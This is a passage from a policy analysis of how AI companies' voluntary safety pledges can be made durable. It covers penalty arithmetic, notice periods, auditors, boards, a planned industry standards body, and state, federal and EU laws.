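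| A shock raises the cost | 60 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | Broken |
| Same shock, certain punishment | 60 | 1 | 40 | 40 | Broken |
| Same shock, rivals under the same rule | 25 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | Broken |
| Same shock, rivals under the same rule, outside audits | 25 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 | Kept |

The shock might be a collapse in investment that leaves the company unable to afford a delayed release. If the delay would cost 60, better detection can't make the company keep its pledge, because even certain punishment costs only 40. Either the penalty must rise above 60 or the cost of delay must fall. Holding rivals to the same rule lowers that cost, since customers have fewer places to go while the company waits. At a cost of 25, the company keeps its pledge if the chance of punishment is above 25/40, or 0.625.

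A company is punished for breaking a pledge only if somebody notices the breach, shows that it was one, and is willing to act. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the overall chance of punishment is their product, about 0.5. Perfect auditors would raise the first two to 1, but the overall chance would rise only to 0.8 because someone must still be willing to punish the company.

A company can also rewrite a pledge instead of breaking it. Suppose it would lose 15 in trust by doing so openly. Even in the last row, where the company would rather keep the pledge than breach it, it would lose less by rewriting it than by doing either. A pledge therefore lasts only if the company loses less by keeping it than it would from the expected penalty for a breach or from a rewrite. Anthropic rewrote its pledge in version 3.0 of its RSP, so protections only against breaches would not have saved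 its promise to pause.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies don't care only about money. Anthropic kept its two contract limits even though it expected to lose billions by doing so. Counting the staff and reputation it might have lost by giving in could make the decision look like self-interest, but this kind of calculation predicts very little because it can be adjusted afterward to fit any outcome.

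Staff can make a pledge harder to drop. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk then said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The break-ins that summer had also given them reasons to say this, so the timing doesn't show how much the resignation mattered.

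Staff pressure can also work against safety pledges. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many had shares whose value depended on the company's success.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows how much it will lose by keeping its pledge. In a real shock its leaders have to guess, and those who already want to release a model may overestimate how much waiting would harm the company.

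### Promises that outsiders can check

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had already disbanded the team when the report came out.

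Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured compliance. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, and the pledge had no yearly minimum. If OpenAI had secured 100 units in July 2023, it would have owed the team 20, which it could provide at 5 a year for four years or leave until the last year. If its total supply then grew to 400 units, 5 a year would be 1.25% of that supply. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected 80 units.

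A better promise would have set a minimum share of OpenAI's current computing power for each quarter, defined which work counted toward it, and let an auditor confirm the figure. OpenAI could have published the share without revealing its total computing power to competitors.

Companies still sign much vaguer pledges. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which came out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland, commit developers to "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Such principles may influence how people think, but it would be very hard to say when a company had broken this commitment.

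Capability thresholds are harder to apply than computing thresholds because capability tests are often ambiguous. Legislators have partly avoided this problem by using quantities a company can count. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That number is a poor guide to danger, since a smaller model with better training may be more capable. But it would work well as a trigger for tests and an outside review, in which the reviewers would judge how dangerous the model is.

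Narrow, explicit limits are also easier to apply. Anthropic, for example, could simply refuse to sign the Pentagon's contract. In an essay that September, Amodei similarly judged that the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on joint testing of models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves. But a narrow limit protects against little beyond what it names, so a company also needs broader rules, even if they are easier to evade.

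### Notice periods and end dates

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework, with a short reason, within 30 days, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The public may still learn of the change too late to influence the decision.

A company could instead promise to announce any weakening in advance. Staff, customers and governments would then have time to object, which would make the change harder. The landmine treaty's six-month notice period shows the danger of a long wait, since governments had to leave before they knew whether they would need mines. Six months is also long enough for an AI company to release several models. A notice period of perhaps 60 days would be more realistic, especially if the old rules still applied to any model already in training when the company gave notice. Without that condition, a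 company could give notice as soon as it saw a worrying test result and release the model two months later.

In a real emergency, temporarily suspending a safety rule may be safer than permanently rewriting it. The company would state which rule it was suspending and why, and the rule would return automatically on a fixed date unless the board renewed the suspension with new reasons. The EPA added an end date to its pandemic policy only after lawsuits and criticism. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets similar time limits on emergency orders against a dangerous model. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the commerce secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

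Putting an end date on the suspension of a safety rule works only if the company expects to be able to comply by then. If the required safeguard is technically impossible, the board will keep renewing the suspension, and the rule will in effect be gone. Even so, the company would have to defend each renewal in public, which it would not have to do if it simply rewrote the rule once.

### Auditors and boards

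Auditors mainly raise the chance that someone notices a breach and can prove it. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including company laptops and badges, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with that access could notice a missed test within days, while a yearly auditor might find it months later. But the access is itself a voluntary pledge, so a company can end it when it becomes inconvenient.

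Access doesn't give outside testers any power over what the company does next. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that testers also need agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and rules that require companies to fix the problems. A company could supply some of this itself by promising in advance to delay a release until its auditor confirms that any serious fault has been fixed.

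The auditors' independence is another difficulty. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety research groups employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free use of the companies' models. Anthropic's competitors object to METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Those ties have not stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about important risks, but competitors who distrust the auditor may not accept its findings as a reason to restrain themselves.

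Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the auditors of the largest developers. An auditor could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The company would still hire its auditor, but an auditor that ignored problems would risk its licence as well as its reputation. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry.

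Board approval costs less than an outside audit and is most useful for decisions to loosen a rule. Directors can make executives explain the decision, and a formal vote makes it harder for anyone to deny responsibility later. Board approval offers less protection in a financial shock, because directors who answer to shareholders face much the same pressure as executives. A trust whose members own no shares should be more independent, provided that shareholders can't easily replace it. Even a promise of board review can be weak. Stan reports that under the timetable for the White House accord, the companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance.

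### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company that expects to lose customers to less careful rivals may be willing to promise more if those rivals do the same. But if every company waits for the others, none of them acts. An agreement can avoid this by taking effect only once a stated number of companies have signed. No company would then be bound before the others, and none could later justify backing out by saying it had expected others to join.

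The signatories would have to decide which rivals must take part for the pledge to bind them. If every rival must, one holdout can cancel the agreement. If the agreement ignores small companies, one of them may catch up and take the others' customers. A reasonable compromise would be to name the companies that must take part, review the list every few months, and specify which safeguards lapse if one of them leaves. Basic protections, such as those against biological misuse, should remain whatever the rivals do. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break competition law. Altman said that OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption, but going ahead without one is easier for safety tests than for a joint limit on the pace of development.

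The leading companies have begun to plan a permanent organisation to set common rules. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body in July 2026. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

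Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have provisionally named their planned AI safety organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary pledges, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The organization's planned work would help with some of the weaknesses of current pledges, particularly the lack of shared definitions.

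*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. It can fine or expel brokers, and those it expels lose most of their business. The AI companies first wanted federal involvement, but by late September they were planning to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Under that plan, a company could leave the new authority and go on selling its models.

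Membership is also uncertain. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some critics fear that the founders would write rules that keep smaller competitors out. White House adviser David Sacks has similarly complained that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage. The critics have a point, since a common rule that makes caution easier for its members may do so partly by weakening competition. Giving outsiders a majority of seats on the body that writes the rules would reduce this danger, but it would also make the founders less eager to join.

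Musk proposed that companies, including leading Chinese developers, test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to show a competitor their best unreleased work.

### Whether firm pledges backfire

A company may drop a strict pledge, as Anthropic did, or avoid admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that crossing a threshold triggers a duty that costs the company 60, but the test is ambiguous, so a company that doesn't declare the crossing has only a 10% chance of being punished. If the penalty is 40, staying silent costs 4 on average, compared with 60 for declaring. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't follow.

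Companies have good reason not to promise the impossible, but softer promises have a drawback too. A company that has promised only to publish its reasoning can keep that promise and still release a dangerous model.

Pledges can also be firm without giving companies such a strong reason to stay silent. A company could promise to apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. It could also divide its response into steps. Reaching an early warning level might require only tighter security and a report to an AI safety institute, at a cost of perhaps 3 in the example above. Since silence costs 4 on average, the company would do better to declare that the model had reached that level. Outside evaluators could then decide whether the model had reached the higher level, where the more demanding duties begin. Those duties would be as demanding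 as before, so the company might still abandon the pledge at that stage, but the evaluators and the institute would already know about the danger.

### A floor in law

A law can stop companies from dropping a pledge altogether. California was the first American state to legislate specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. California's law also protects whistleblowers, which should make breaches more likely to come to light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims about them.

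The requirements differ less than the possible fines.

| Law or bill | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies can show compliance by following the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
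| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version, not law) | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, with a yearly audit | $1 million per violation per day |

For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A single 100-day violation could cost it $100 million under the FRONTIER Act. California's fine would deter a purely self-interested company only if breaking its framework saved less than $1 million. California's bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a legislative analysis, but even that is small compared with the revenue at stake in a major release. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

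Fining a company for breaking its own safety framework could also encourage companies to write less demanding ones. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation may be only administrative, but it could leave the company's more ambitious promises purely voluntary. Minimum requirements set by a regulator would limit how far a company could weaken the legally binding framework.

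Signing the European code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show some other way of meeting the mandatory duties behind it. This gives companies a practical reason to sign and makes leaving less attractive than it would be under a purely voluntary agreement.

The newest federal bills would go further than requiring a framework. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. They describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A licensing rule would change companies' incentives most, because they could not legally sell a model until they had complied. It would also rely heavily on regulators who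 understand the tests, and the American testing centre has lost staff.

### When the government is the source of the shock

Law is most useful when the pressure to drop a safety commitment comes from competitors or investors. If the pressure comes from the government, the officials who should enforce a safety rule may be the ones who want companies to drop it. For example, only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, so companies won't be fined if the attorney general decides not to act.

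A legislature can also remove legal minimum standards. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in Congress would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House had argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models.

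Replacing state laws with a federal one could still strengthen safety if the federal law were stricter and lasted. LawAI, a research group, opposed the June draft but thought a version with narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed and a later administration stopped enforcing it, California's rules would still be in place.

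It is harder to protect a company that the government punishes for keeping a safety limit. The punishment raises the cost of keeping the pledge, and neither auditors nor fines for breaches would reduce that cost. The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection against arbitrary orders. If the commerce secretary restricted a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, the company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic under procurement laws, which that procedure would not cover.

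Laws in several jurisdictions protect a pledge better than a law in only one, just as a research group is safer with funders whose wealth comes from different sources. A new American president can't repeal the EU's AI Act, but could press European governments to enforce it less strictly. Companies can also write some safety terms into contracts with customers or lenders, who could sue if the company broke them. A government could still threaten the company, but to end the obligation it would have to change the law or persuade the customers or lenders to release the company.
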